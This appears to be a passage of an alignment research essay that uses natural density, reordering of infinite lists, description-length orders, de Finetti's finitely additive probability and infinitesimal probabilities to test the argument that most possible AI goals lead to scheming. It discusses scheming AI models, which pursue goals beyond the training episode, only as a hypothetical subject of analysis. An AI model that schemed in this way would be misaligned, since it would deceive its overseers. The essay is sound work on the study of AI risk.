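Under the standard rules of probability, the goals on an infinite list can't all have equal probability, but we can still ask whether the share of scheming goals among the first n approaches a limit as n grows. Number theorists call this limit the natural density when they apply the same method to sets of whole numbers. For a list of goals, "most possible goals lead to scheming" would then mean that the share of scheming goals approaches a number close to 1. But the limit depends on the order of the list. If there are infinitely many scheming goals and infinitely many benign ones, reordering the same list can make the share approach any number from 0 to 1, or no limit at all.

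### How density works

To find the density of a set S of whole numbers, we count how many of the numbers from 1 to n belong to S, divide by n, and take the limit as n grows:

d(S) = lim (n → ∞) |S ∩ {1, 2, …, n}| / n

The upright bars mean "the number of members of", and S ∩ {1, 2, …, n} contains the members of S that are no greater than n.

The even numbers have density 1/2. If n is even, half of the numbers up to n are even. If n is odd, the share falls short of a half by 1/(2n), which is 10 percentage points when n is 5 and 0.05 when n is 999, and approaches zero as n grows. Similarly, the multiples of 3 have density 1/3 and the multiples of 100 have density 1/100.

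The perfect squares have density 0. At most √n of the first n positive integers are squares, so their share is at most 1/√n, which approaches 0 as n grows. Squares make up 10% of the first 100 numbers, 1% of the first 10,000 and 0.1% of the first million. A finite set also has density 0, because its count stops growing as n increases. Five thousand numbers are at most 0.5% of the first million and at most 0.0005% of the first billion. A set that leaves out only finitely many numbers therefore has density 1.

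Density therefore distinguishes the even numbers from the squares, which cardinality cannot do. Like a probability distribution, density is never negative, the whole list has density 1, and if two sets don't overlap and each has a density, the density of their union is the sum. Each individual position has density 0, so the equal-probability condition also holds.

But countable additivity fails, since each single position has density 0 and together they make up the whole list, which has density 1. The same thing happens if we group goals by the length of their English descriptions. Only finitely many goals have a description of any given length, so each group has density 0, but together the groups contain every goal.

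A set with density 0 need not be rare near the start of the list. The prime numbers have density 0, but they make up about 7.8% of the first million numbers and 3.8% of the first trillion. Replacing the first trillion entries of a list with anything else would not change any set's density.

### Sets that have no density

For some sets, the share never settles toward a single value. Wenmackers, in *On the Limits of Comparing Subset Sizes within N* (2024), gives the example of the numbers whose binary form has an odd number of digits. In binary, 4 is 100 and 7 is 111. The set contains 1, then 4 to 7, then 16 to 31, and so on. Each block of numbers with the same binary length is larger than all the earlier blocks combined, so each new block changes the share substantially. The set contains 5 of the first 7 numbers, 5 of the first 15, 21 of the first 31, and 21 of the first 63.

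If k is odd, the number of members with at most k binary digits is 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 2^(k−1), which equals (2^(k+1) − 1)/3. There are 2^k − 1 numbers with at most k digits, so the share of members is close to 2/3. The numbers with k + 1 digits add no members and bring the total to 2^(k+1) − 1, so the share falls to exactly 1/3. The share keeps swinging between these values however far we count.

The numbers whose decimal form starts with 1 have no density either. They make up 1 of the first 9 numbers, 11 of the first 99 and 111 of the first 999, which is 1/9 each time. But every number from 1,000 to 1,999 starts with 1, so the share rises to 1,111 out of 1,999, or about 5/9, before it falls back to 1/9 at 9,999.

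Longer blocks can produce wider swings. Wenmackers describes a set that contains 3 and 4, then 17 to 256, then 65,537 to about 4.3 billion, where each block or gap ends at the square of the number where the one before it ended. The set's share of the numbers up to 256 is 94.5%, but its share is under 0.4% up to 65,536 and above 99.99% up to 4.3 billion. If the scheming goals had these positions, someone who checked the first 65,536 goals would conclude that scheming goals are very rare, while someone who checked the first 4.3 billion would conclude that almost all goals are scheming goals. Mathematicians can extend density so that every set gets a value, but there are many ways to do so.

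Even if two sets each have a density, their intersection may not. Let A be the even numbers, and let B contain one number from each of the pairs (2, 3), (4, 5), (6, 7) and so on. The two numbers in a pair have the same binary length. B contains the even number if that length is odd, and the odd number if it is even. Since B has one number from each pair, its density is 1/2, the same as A's. But the numbers in both A and B are the even numbers of odd binary length, and their share of the first n numbers keeps swinging between about 1/6 and 1/3 as n grows. The share of numbers in A or B swings too, between about 2/3 and 5/6. Similarly, half of all goals could be scheming goals and half could involve money, while the scheming goals that involve money have no definite share.

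### The same goals in a different order

Suppose there are infinitely many scheming goals, s1, s2, s3, …, and infinitely many benign goals, b1, b2, b3, …. If we alternate them as s1, b1, s2, b2, …, the scheming share of the first n goals approaches 1/2 as n grows. If we instead repeatedly list the next ninety-nine scheming goals followed by the next benign goal, the share approaches 0.99. Both lists contain every goal exactly once. The second list omits no benign goals, because benign goal number k appears at position 100k.

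The scheming share has no limit if the list alternates between scheming and benign goals in blocks that are each ten times longer than the last. Such a list starts with one scheming goal, then ten benign ones, then a hundred scheming ones, then a thousand benign ones. The share is 1/11 after the first 11 goals, 101/111 after the first 111, and 1/11 again after the first 1,111. It keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%.

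A simple rule produces any share r between 0 and 1. At each step, compare the number of scheming goals listed so far with r times the number of all goals listed so far. If the number of scheming goals is smaller, list the next scheming goal. Otherwise, list the next benign one. When r is 0.7, the rule gives

b, s, s, s, b, s, s, b, s, s

and then repeats, with seven scheming goals in every ten.

To prove that the rule works, let D be the number of scheming goals listed so far minus r times the number of all goals listed so far. D starts at 0. Listing a scheming goal raises D by 1 − r, and listing a benign goal lowers it by r. The rule raises D only when D is negative, so D never goes above 1 − r. It lowers D only when D is zero or positive, so D never goes below −r. After n goals, the scheming share is r + D/n, which differs from r by less than 1/n, so it approaches r. The rule also cannot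 list only one kind of goal from some point on, because that would push D past one of its bounds. Every goal therefore appears at some finite position.

The rule fails when r is exactly 1, because it lists one benign goal and then never lists another. In that case, we can put the benign goals at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the scheming goals everywhere else. The squares have density 0, so the scheming share approaches 1. Swapping the two classes makes that share approach 0.

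Brech, Brendle and Telles (2024) state in *Density Cardinals* that reordering the natural numbers can give any density, or none, to any set that is infinite and leaves out infinitely many numbers. Order makes no difference only when the set or its complement is finite. They compare this result to Bernhard Riemann's theorem about infinite sums. The sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … is about 0.693, but if we take two negative terms after each positive one, the same terms add up to half as much. Other orders can give any total.

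Brech and colleagues proved that, for any such set that has a density, almost all reorderings (in a precise topological sense) make its share swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1. This happens because no finite part of a list limits what can come later. After any first million goals, we can still list scheming goals until their share passes 99%, and then benign goals until it drops below 1%.

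### Jaynes and the relabelling paradox

The physicist Edwin Jaynes had made the same point about whole numbers. In *Probability Theory* (2003), he writes that a random whole number can have any probability strictly between 0 and 1 of being even, depending on the limiting process. He accepts infinite sets as well-behaved limits of finite sets, and he thinks the paradoxes arise when people ask a question whose answer depends on the limit without first specifying it. By this standard, "What share of possible goals are scheming goals?" is an incomplete question. A defender of the counting argument would have to name the finite sets of goals to start from and explain why they should grow in one way and not another.

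Bartha sets out a paradox about relabelling, which he credits to Norton, that shows what goes wrong if we ignore this. Take any list of goals a1, a2, a3 and so on. If we treat the list evenly, the odd-numbered goals should have probability 1/2, and every fourth goal starting from the first (a1, a5, a9, …) should have probability 1/4. Now make a new list of the same goals:

- Put a1, a5, a9, … in the odd positions 1, 3, 5, …
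- Put a3, a7, a11, … in positions 2, 6, 10, …
- Put the even-numbered goals a2, a4, a6, … in positions 4, 8, 12, …

The new list begins a1, a3, a5, a2, a9, a7, a13, a4. The goals in its odd positions are a1, a5, a9 and so on. By the same reasoning as before, they should have probability 1/2, but under the old list they had probability 1/4. If they were the scheming goals, reordering the list would double the probability of a schemer, even though the goals and the training had not changed.

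Bartha argues by analogy with a line that relabelling does matter. Suppose we squeeze the left half of the line from 0 to 1 into its left quarter and stretch the right half to fill the rest. Every point gets a new label, but nobody infers that a random point is as likely to land in the left quarter as in the left half. A uniform distribution on a line depends on distances, and the squeezing changes them. In Bartha's view, a list also has distances, and a relabelling should preserve probabilities only if it shifts everything by a fixed number of places, rearranges finitely many items, or does both. He proves that these relabellings are consistent with one another, in that they never make a set twice as probable as itself. They also leave every density unchanged.

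For goals, this answer works only if distances on the list correspond to something real, so that it matters whether the paperclip goal is four places from the staple goal or forty.

### Rules for choosing an order

A defender of density could object that the lists above are rigged, because to put ninety-nine scheming goals before each benign one, we have to know which goals are which before we place them. Wenmackers's paper on cosmology makes this objection to an example by the physicist Paul Steinhardt. In the example, a sack holds infinitely many pennies and infinitely many quarters. We can sort them into piles with one penny for each quarter, or ten pennies for each quarter, so we can't tell from the sack alone how common the pennies are. Wenmackers replies that these ways of sorting involve "peeking". Whoever labels the coins may take account of those already labelled, but must not look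 at the next coin before labelling it. Drawing coins blindly from the sack would satisfy this condition.

The condition excludes the rule that reaches any share r, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining orders to use. Drawing goals at random doesn't solve this, because a random draw from an infinite set of goals already requires a probability distribution, which the order was meant to replace. The defender needs an order that people have a reason to use whether or not they care about scheming.

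The best candidate for ordering the goals is the length of their descriptions. Listing the shortest first looks natural, and we can do it without knowing which goals lead to scheming. But a description's length depends on the language it is written in, so different languages can give different orders.

Suppose a language describes goals in bits (0s and 1s). The first bit shows whether a goal is scheming or benign, and the next n bits give its content. Each class has 2^n goals with n content bits. Among goals with at most N content bits, each class has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^N = 2^(N+1) − 1 goals, so the scheming share is 1/2.

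Suppose that every benign description must also include the three bits 000 after the first bit. These bits carry no information, and adding or deleting them translates between the two languages. But a benign goal that had length n now has length n + 3. Up to length N, there are still 2^(N+1) − 1 scheming goals, but only 2^(N−2) − 1 benign ones. When N is 10, there are 2,047 scheming goals and 255 benign ones. As N grows, the ratio approaches 8 to 1, so the limiting scheming share rises from 1/2 to 8/9. If the scheming descriptions had the extra bits instead, their share would be 1/9. Each further bit added to the benign descriptions doubles the ratio, and seven bits in total are enough to take the scheming share above 99%.

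Ordinary conventions have the same effect as a meaningless prefix on one class, even though the prefix may look like another way of peeking. Two versions of English could express all the same goals but differ in what "paperclips" means by default. If it means paperclips over all time, the benign goal needs the extra words "in this episode", which take 16 characters with the space before them. If it means paperclips in this episode, the scheming goal needs "over all time", which takes 14. Suppose that the number of things one can name doubles with each extra character, which is slow growth for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. The first convention then gives 2^16, or 65,536, scheming goals for every benign one, and the second gives 2^14, or 16,384, benign goals for every scheming one.

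Computer scientists have found such a case in languages that nobody designed with this question in mind. *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* (David, Grygiel and colleagues, 2009) studies the lambda calculus and combinatory logic, two very simple programming languages that can express the same computations. The share of programs of a given size that must eventually stop, whatever order their steps are carried out in, approaches 1 in the lambda calculus and 0 in combinatory logic as the size grows. Yet there are translations in both directions that preserve whether a program must stop.

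David and colleagues explain the difference by what large programs contain. In combinatory logic, almost every sufficiently large program contains any given piece of program. One such piece can run for ever, so almost every large program can too. In the lambda calculus, any given self-contained piece is missing from almost every large program. The two results are consistent because translating the variables of the lambda calculus into combinatory logic makes programs much longer, so lambda calculus programs of the same size have many different sizes after translation. Whether a program stops is a fact about its behaviour, as is whether an AI schemes, yet the share of large programs that are sure to stop is close to one in the lambda calculus and close to zero in combinatory logic.

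### The longest descriptions dominate the ratio

These large effects arise because long descriptions vastly outnumber short ones. There are 2^N strings of exactly N bits and 2^(N+1) − 1 strings of at most N bits, including the empty string, so about half of all strings up to a given length have exactly that length. About three quarters have one of the two greatest lengths, and 99.9% have one of the ten greatest, even when N is a trillion. With an alphabet of 27 characters instead of two, the longest strings make up about 96% of the total.

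The limiting share therefore doesn't depend on goals that people could write down. If every goal with a description under a billion bits were benign, and 99% of the goals at each greater length were scheming, the scheming share would still approach 99%. A trained model stores a finite number of bits, so beyond some length the descriptions presumably belong to goals that no model of its size could have. This result is awkward for an order that was appealing because it puts simple goals first. A defender could give short descriptions more probability, but that would mean weighting goals by simplicity instead of counting them.

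The share of scheming goals among very long descriptions can also depend on a small detail of how goals combine. Suppose a long description is a list of 50 wishes, one wish in ten reaches beyond the episode, and a single such wish makes the whole goal a scheming goal. Only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of these lists have no such wish, so about 99.5% are scheming goals, and the share approaches 100% as the lists get longer. If instead one item in ten is a restriction, such as "and do all of this only within the episode", and a single restriction applies to the whole list, the same arithmetic makes about 99.5% of the lists benign. Counting isn't enough to choose between these two rules, because the choice depends on how goals form in a trained model.

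### Limiting ratios and cut-offs

Counting all the goals up to a given length is slightly different from taking the natural density of a list. In the first bit language, suppose we list goals by length and, within each length, put all the benign goals before the scheming ones. The scheming share of the list so far is 1/2 at the end of each length, but it falls to about 1/3 after the benign goals of the next length. Because the share keeps moving between these values, it has no limit, so the scheming goals have no natural density in this list.

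To get 1/2, we have to look only at certain cut-offs. In general, we can choose any series of finite sets of goals G1, G2, G3, …, each containing the one before, such that every goal belongs to one of them sooner or later. The limiting ratio of the scheming goals S is then

lim (k → ∞) |S ∩ Gk| / |Gk|

Natural density is the case in which Gk contains the first k goals on a list. If a set has a natural density, any series of cut-offs along the same list gives the same value. If it doesn't, the value can depend on the cut-offs. For the set of numbers with an odd number of binary digits, cutting off at 3, 15, 63 and so on gives 1/3, while cutting off at 7, 31, 127 and so on gives 2/3.

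Using growing sets of goals that don't follow a single list allows even more freedom. Suppose a goal combines two weights, both positive whole numbers: i for doing well in the present episode, and j for some result in the far future. Suppose the model schemes if j is greater than i. If we cap both weights at n and let n grow, the scheming share approaches 1/2. If we cap i at n and j at 10n, it approaches 95%. If we cap i at 10n and j at n, it approaches 5%. All three series eventually include every pair of weights. None of them uses information about which goals lead to scheming, and it's hard to see which is the natural choice, since the units of the two weights are arbitrary.

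An ordinary, countably additive distribution doesn't have this problem. In the earlier example, the goals have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the even-numbered goals are the scheming ones, and the probability of a schemer is 1/3. Suppose we calculate the probability of a schemer given that the goal belongs to G1, then to G2, and so on. As Wenmackers notes, a theorem of standard probability theory guarantees that these conditional probabilities approach the unconditional 1/3, whichever growing series we choose. With equal weights there is no underlying distribution, so the series itself determines the result.

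Cosmologists have the same difficulty with the infinitely many pocket universes that some theories of inflation predict. They could count the share that has some property among the universes that form before a certain time, then make that time later and later. But observers disagree about which universe formed first, and different definitions of "the same time" give different shares.

### "Most" nearby possible worlds

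Philosophers who study luck have argued over whether "most" makes sense for infinite sets. On Duncan Pritchard's account, an event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in most of the possible worlds that closely resemble it. You are lucky to win a lottery because you lose in most nearby worlds. But *On luck and modality* (Hill, 2020) uses the example of a lottery winner called Smith to show that there are infinitely many nearby worlds of both kinds. For any world in which Smith wins, we can describe another that differs only in where his car stands in his driveway, and we can do the same for any world in which he loses. Hill concludes that talk of proportions of nearby worlds is "nonsensical", like saying that there are more odd numbers than primes.

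Density offers a possible answer, since the odd numbers have density 1/2 and the primes have density 0. Carter and Peterson had already used it in *The Modal Account of Luck Revisited* (2017) to reply to a reviewer who raised the same problem. They point out that the perfect squares become scarcer as we count upwards, and suggest that the worlds in which you win could be scarce in a similar sense. In their account, an event E has a density d(E, x) among the worlds at each distance x from the actual one. The degree of luck is the total of 1 − d(E, x) over all distances, with nearer worlds counting for more.

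The analogy leaves out the order of listing. Squares are scarce when we take the whole numbers in their usual order, but we could list the same numbers so that 99% of them were squares. Ordering worlds by their distance from the actual world may leave infinitely many at the same distance, and d(E, x) has no definite value until someone says how to count or measure those. Carter and Peterson say that an intuitive understanding of density is enough for their purposes. That may be true for a lottery, where everyone already agrees on the odds, but it would not be enough for goals, because people disagree about their odds.

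Clarke (2022), in *Luck and Proportions of Infinite Sets*, answers Hill by comparing the sets with a measure instead of density. He mentions the appeal to density only in a footnote, where he remarks that Carter and Peterson seem to accept the reviewer's claim that "most" has no mathematical meaning here. Clarke rejects that claim. The numbers from 0 to 1 can be paired one-to-one with the numbers from 0 to 2, but the first interval is still half as long. In Hill's example, each world combines one of n lottery results with a position in the driveway, which we can represent as a number from 0 to 1. The worlds in which Smith wins form one interval of length 1, and the worlds in which he loses form n − 1 such intervals. Smith therefore wins in 1/n of the worlds, as we would expect.

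Clarke shows that two infinite sets can differ in size in a useful sense even when their members can be paired one to one. So an infinite goal space doesn't by itself make "most goals" meaningless. But his example has a finite number of tickets and a driveway whose length we can measure, and he gives each ticket equal weight. To use the same approach, a defender of the counting argument would need to find a similar structure in the space of goals.

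## Changing the rules of probability to allow a uniform distribution

Another way to treat all the goals on an infinite list alike is to change the rules of probability. There are three main proposals. De Finetti drops countable additivity, which lets every goal have probability 0 while the whole list has probability 1. Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers allow infinitely small probabilities. Norton gives up numerical probabilities. All three proposals are consistent, but none supports the counting argument when there are infinitely many scheming goals and infinitely many benign ones. Under the first two, the probability of scheming can be almost anything, depending on choices that have nothing to do with treating goals equally. Norton's proposal gives the scheming goals and the benign goals the same rank.

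### Dropping countable additivity

De Finetti drops countable additivity but keeps the other rules of probability, including finite additivity. The impossibility proof then fails, because the zero probabilities of infinitely many individual goals no longer have to add up to the probability of the whole list. Any finite set of goals has probability 0, and any set that leaves out only finitely many goals has probability 1.

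Natural density has these properties, but some sets have no density, and de Finetti wanted every set to have a probability. Wenmackers and Horsten (2010), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries*, describe a way to give the remaining sets a probability by replacing the ordinary limit with a Hahn-Banach limit. This limit assigns a number to every bounded sequence and agrees with the ordinary limit whenever there is one. The share of scheming goals among the first n is always between 0 and 1, so it always has a Hahn-Banach limit.

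We can construct such a limit with an ultrafilter, a rule that classifies every set of cut-offs on the list as "large" or "small". Finite sets are small, the overlap of two large sets is large, and for any set, either it or its complement is large, but not both. The probability of scheming is in the upper half of the range from 0 to 1 if the scheming share is above 1/2 at a large set of cut-offs, and in the lower half otherwise. We then split that half in two and repeat the test, which narrows the range to a single number. Finite additivity still holds, because the shares of two non-overlapping sets of goals add up at every cut-off.

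The result depends on the ultrafilter. In the earlier list, alternating blocks of scheming and benign goals grow tenfold, so the scheming share keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%. If the ends of the scheming blocks form a large set of cut-offs under the ultrafilter, the probability of scheming is 10/11, or about 91%. If the ends of the benign blocks form a large set, it is 1/11, or about 9%. Other ultrafilters can give any value in between. Nobody can write out a complete ultrafilter of this kind, because the proof that one exists relies on a form of the axiom of choice.

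Giving every goal the same probability doesn't require listing the goals in any particular order. We can reorder the list so that the share of scheming goals approaches any number from 0 to 1 as we go down it, and then extend the density of the reordered list to every set. Every goal still has probability zero, and finite additivity still holds. The probability of scheming can therefore be 0%, 1%, 99%, or 100%.

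This freedom didn't trouble de Finetti, as Wenmackers notes. He thought of probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, and of the rules as limits on which beliefs fit together, so he expected reasonable people to disagree. But the counting argument is supposed to give people a reason to expect scheming. Treating every individual goal alike doesn't provide that reason, because two people can both do so while one gives scheming a probability of 99% and the other gives it 1%.

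### Three meanings of "uniform"

One could try to narrow the range with a stricter definition of "uniform". On a finite list, there is only one sensible definition, which is that every item has the same probability. Lei and Kadane (2018), in *On the probability that two random integers are coprime*, compare three definitions for the whole numbers:

- **Limiting frequency:** if a set has a natural density, its probability equals that density.
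- **Shift invariance:** moving every member of a set one place along the list doesn't change the set's probability.
- **Residue classes:** for every whole number k, a set that contains every k-th position has probability 1/k.

The first definition is the strictest. Any distribution that matches limiting frequencies is also shift-invariant, and any shift-invariant distribution treats residue classes equally, but neither implication holds in reverse. As an example of the second implication, shifting the positions 1, 4, 7, … by one gives 2, 5, 8, …, and shifting again gives 3, 6, 9, …. A shift-invariant distribution must therefore give all three sets the same probability, which is 1/3 because together they make up the list.

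Lei and Kadane show that the definition can change the answer to a familiar question. Two whole numbers are coprime if no number greater than 1 divides both of them. The chance that 2 divides both numbers should be 1/4, the chance that 3 divides both should be 1/9, and so on for every prime. The chance that no prime divides both is then

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/25) × … = 6/π²

which is about 61%. If we count the coprime pairs among all pairs of numbers up to n, their share does approach 6/π², and every distribution that matches limiting frequencies gives this answer. But under shift invariance or equal residue classes, the probability can be any number from 0 to 6/π².

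The probability that two numbers are coprime can't be higher than 6/π², because residue classes determine how often each prime divides both numbers. The primes 2, 3 and 5 alone limit the probability to 64%, and further primes bring the limit down towards 6/π². The probability can be lower because there are blocks of every size without any coprime pairs. For instance, 14 and 15 each share a factor with both 20 and 21, which gives a two-by-two block. A distribution that averages over larger and larger blocks of this kind gives coprime pairs probability zero. It is still shift-invariant, because moving a huge block by one place changes only its edges.

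The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose every goal on the list is benign except for one scheming goal at position 10, two starting at position 100, three starting at position 1,000, and so on. Only 16 of the first million goals are scheming, and the density of scheming goals over the whole list is zero, so the limiting-frequency definition gives scheming a probability of zero. But we can also define a distribution by averaging over the runs of scheming goals, which get longer without limit, and that distribution gives scheming a probability of 1. Both distributions are shift-invariant and don't change if we rearrange finitely many goals, so both respect the relabellings that Bartha accepts.

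A defender of the counting argument would therefore need something like the limiting-frequency definition, but that definition makes the answer depend on the order of the list and gives no unique answer for sets without a density. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, try to solve the second problem. They start from a property of ordinary uniform distributions. If a point is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval and we learn that it is in the left half, then it is equally likely to be anywhere in that half.

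To apply this idea to a list, Kerkvliet and Meester take a set C that has a density, number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keep only the members whose new numbers belong to another set A. The probability of what remains should be the probability of C times the probability of A. For example, if C contains the even numbers and A contains the multiples of 3, this leaves the multiples of 6, with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. They add two technical conditions. If one set's running count is always at least as high as another's, that set must be at least as probable, and the part of the list beyond any given point must have probability 1.

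These conditions determine the probability of some sets that have no density. That probability is the set's logarithmic density, which gives position n a weight of 1/n instead of counting every position equally. In the list whose blocks grow tenfold, each block has about the same total weight, so the probability of scheming is 1/2. But if each block ends at the square of the position where the last one ended, the logarithmic share never converges and keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. Kerkvliet and Meester prove that their conditions determine a unique probability only when the logarithmic average converges in a suitably uniform way. Even for those sets, reordering the goals can change the probability.

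### The betting argument for countable additivity

Even if de Finetti is right to drop countable additivity, uniform distributions over goals are too varied to support the counting argument. His critics would keep countable additivity, which would rule out such distributions. Their best-known argument is that someone who believed in a uniform distribution would accept a guaranteed loss.

In this argument, your probability for an event is the price you would consider fair for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. If every goal has probability zero, you should be willing to give away, for each goal, a bet that pays $1 if the model has that goal. Anyone who collects all these bets will win $1 from you, because the model has exactly one of the goals. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

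De Finetti replied that the argument depends on assuming that a collection of fair bets is fair as a whole. As Howson explains, de Finetti knew that this isn't strictly true even for a few bets, because people dislike risk, but he accepted it as an approximation for small sums. The betting arguments for the other rules of probability use at most three bets at a time. The argument for countable additivity uses infinitely many, and de Finetti thought extending the assumption that far begged the question. He therefore required only that no finite collection of bets lead to a certain loss. The uniform distribution meets this requirement. For example, if you give away bets on the first million goals, you lose nothing if the model has a later one.

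Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* sets out another reason to distrust infinite collections of bets, which the philosopher Vann McGee found. Suppose you bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. In the first bet, you lose £1 if toss 1 is heads and win £3 if it is tails. In the second, you lose £4 if toss 1 is tails and win £12 if the first tails comes on toss 2. In the third, you lose £12 if the first tails comes on toss 2 and win £32 if it comes on toss 3. The series continues in this way, and each bet has an expected gain of £1. But if you take all the bets, you end up £1 poorer however the coin lands. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for example, you lose £1 on the first bet, win £12 on the second and lose £12 on the third. Beliefs about a fair coin satisfy countable additivity, so a certain loss on infinitely many bets doesn't show that someone's beliefs are irrational.

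Lopez-Wild replies that McGee's example works only because the stakes grow without limit. The statistician David Freedman proved that if the running total of the bets must stay within a fixed bound, beliefs can lead to a certain loss if and only if they violate countable additivity. The free bets on goals stay within such a bound, since you never lose more than $1.

Lopez-Wild also says that McGee's bets go wrong because the expected gain of the whole series is not the limit of the expected gains of its finite parts. This explanation is less helpful against de Finetti, because the free bets have the same mismatch. For someone who believes in the uniform distribution, the first n free bets have an expected gain of zero for every n, but the whole collection has an expected gain of −$1. A follower of de Finetti could therefore reject both collections for the same reason. The argument then depends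 on whether bounded stakes are enough to make an infinite collection of bets acceptable.

Bartha accepts the betting argument but denies that it applies to single tickets. Any positive price for a bet on one ticket would be too high, because the same price would have to apply to every ticket. But a price of zero is too low, because the bet would cost nothing and might pay off. Bartha concludes that there is no fair price, and compares tickets in pairs instead. Suppose you win $1 if the model has goal 5, lose $1 if it has goal 8, and neither win nor lose otherwise. If you consider this bet fair, you regard the two goals as equally likely. Single goals have no probabilities to add up, so countable additivity isn't violated. A large set, such as every second goal, can still have a probability of 1/2, but that value comes from shifting the list, so it depends on the list's order.

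De Finetti also objected that countable additivity is an arbitrary stopping point. If infinitely many probabilities must add up when we can list them, he saw no reason why they shouldn't also have to when we can't. But that stronger rule would exclude a fair spinner, since each exact angle has probability 0 and all the angles together have probability 1. Easwaran's *Why Countable Additivity?* gives two arguments for countable additivity that don't extend to the stronger rule.

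Easwaran's first argument, which develops a suggestion by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, requires only that you accept bets at prices better than fair. You can charge 1/3 of a dollar for the bet on goal 1, 1/9 for goal 2, 1/27 for goal 3, and so on, instead of giving the bets away. If you think each goal has probability zero, every sale looks like a good deal, but you collect only 50 cents in total and must pay out $1. This doesn't work for the spinner, because there are uncountably many angles, and uncountably many positive payments add up to an infinite amount, which more than covers the loss. This difference answers the charge of arbitrariness, though de Finetti could still refuse to add up infinitely many bets.

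In the second argument, which doesn't involve bets, Easwaran assumes that if two lotteries have the same tickets and one winner each, neither can give every ticket a higher chance of winning than the other does. Otherwise every ticket-holder would prefer the same lottery, although each lottery has only one prize. A uniform draw breaks this rule because it gives every goal probability zero, while a draw with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives every goal a positive probability.

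A defender of de Finetti could point out that some infinite sets are more likely in the uniform draw. For example, the set of goals after the first million has probability 1 in the uniform draw and almost zero in the weighted one. Easwaran thinks this makes matters worse, because each of those later goals is still more likely in the weighted draw. The rule is plausible, but our confidence in it comes from finite lotteries, where it follows from finite additivity. For infinite lotteries, it rules out every violation of countable additivity, so someone who rejects countable additivity has little reason to accept it.

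Howson argues from logic rather than preferences. We normally assume that if we are certain of some premises, we can be certain of anything that follows from them. Finite additivity guarantees this in ordinary (first-order) logic, where any conclusion that follows from infinitely many premises also follows from finitely many of them. But it doesn't do so for infinite lists of events. In a uniform draw, each statement "the model doesn't have goal n" is certain, but together these statements imply that the model has none of the goals, which is impossible. Howson therefore wants certainty to carry over from any countable list of premises to their conclusions. This rule is weaker than countable additivity but still excludes the uniform draw. He leaves open whether we should also accept countable additivity.

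### Learning from evidence with a uniform distribution

Howson's main reason for rejecting the uniform draw is an example by the mathematician Lester Dubins, who described it to de Finetti. We can restate it in terms of goals. Suppose there are two hypotheses about training. According to the uniform hypothesis, training draws a goal uniformly from the list. According to the weighted hypothesis, it draws goal 1 with probability 1/2, goal 2 with probability 1/4, goal 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. You consider the two hypotheses equally likely, and then researchers find out that the model has goal n. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of the uniform hypothesis is now

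(1/2 × 0) / (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2^n) = 0

This is true for every n, so you know in advance that whichever goal the researchers find, you will be certain that the uniform hypothesis is false. Yet before they look, you give it a probability of 50%. Even if you started out 99.9% sure of it, finding any particular goal would reduce that probability to zero.

Information about classes of goals doesn't have this effect. Suppose the even-numbered goals are the scheming ones, and the uniform hypothesis gives them a probability of 1/2 while the weighted hypothesis gives them 1/3. If you learn only that the model has a scheming goal, the probability of the uniform hypothesis rises from 50% to 60%. If you learn only that the goal is benign, it falls to about 43%. Evidence can therefore support either hypothesis unless it identifies the exact goal, in which case it always favors the weighted hypothesis.

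De Finetti accepted this result. He wrote that such surprises seem paradoxical "only until we become accustomed to them", and he suggested a betting rule that ignores the updated probabilities. For example, you could bet on the weighted hypothesis if the goal is one of the first ten, and on the uniform hypothesis otherwise. If the uniform hypothesis is true, the goal comes after the first ten with probability 1, so you win. If the weighted hypothesis is true, you lose only if the goal comes after the first ten, which has a probability of 1/1,024. By your original probabilities, you have a 99.95% chance of winning. Someone who follows Bayes's theorem always bets on the weighted hypothesis and has only a 50% chance. A cut-off at twenty goals would be better still, and there is no best cut-off because a later one always improves your chances.

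Howson agreed that the betting rule works, but thought it left the conflict between the two sets of probabilities unresolved. His earlier paper, *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (Howson 2014), argues that de Finetti's reasons for rejecting countable additivity are compelling and that the example isn't really a paradox. It attributes the apparent fault to the rule that people should update their beliefs by Bayes's theorem. In *Beyond finite additivity*, published after his death, he called giving up that rule "a strategy of despair", because Bayesians use it to learn from experience, and preferred to give up the uniform draw.

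For AI goals, the same problem arises even if we don't identify the exact goal. There are only finitely many English descriptions shorter than a trillion characters, so under any uniform distribution of de Finetti's kind, the probability that one of them describes the model's goal is zero, regardless of how the list is ordered. Anyone who thinks that a model's goal must fit in the model's finite memory therefore has evidence against a uniform draw from the infinite list, whatever they think about the betting argument.

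### Infinitely small probabilities

Wenmackers and Horsten describe four intuitions about a fair lottery: all tickets have the same probability, every set of tickets has a probability, a set's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its tickets, and the labels on the tickets make no difference. A finite lottery satisfies all four. De Finetti's infinite lottery fails the third, because a set of tickets with positive probability can consist entirely of tickets with probability zero. Wenmackers and Horsten prefer to keep the first three and give up the fourth.

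A uniform distribution over an infinite list of goals is possible if each goal can have an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) develops this idea into a general theory, in which each goal has probability 1/α, where α is an infinite number that represents the size of the list. The proof that a uniform distribution is impossible no longer works, because it assumes that finitely many copies of any positive probability can add up to more than 1. A million goals, for example, have a total probability of 1,000,000/α, which is still infinitesimal.

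We can represent α by the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, …, which gives the number of goals at each cut-off. Then 1/α is the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, and an ordinary number such as 1/2 is the sequence 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, …. We add, multiply and divide these sequences term by term. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a large set of cut-offs, where the ultrafilter determines which sets count as large. The terms of 1/α eventually fall below any given ordinary positive number, so 1/α is infinitesimal.

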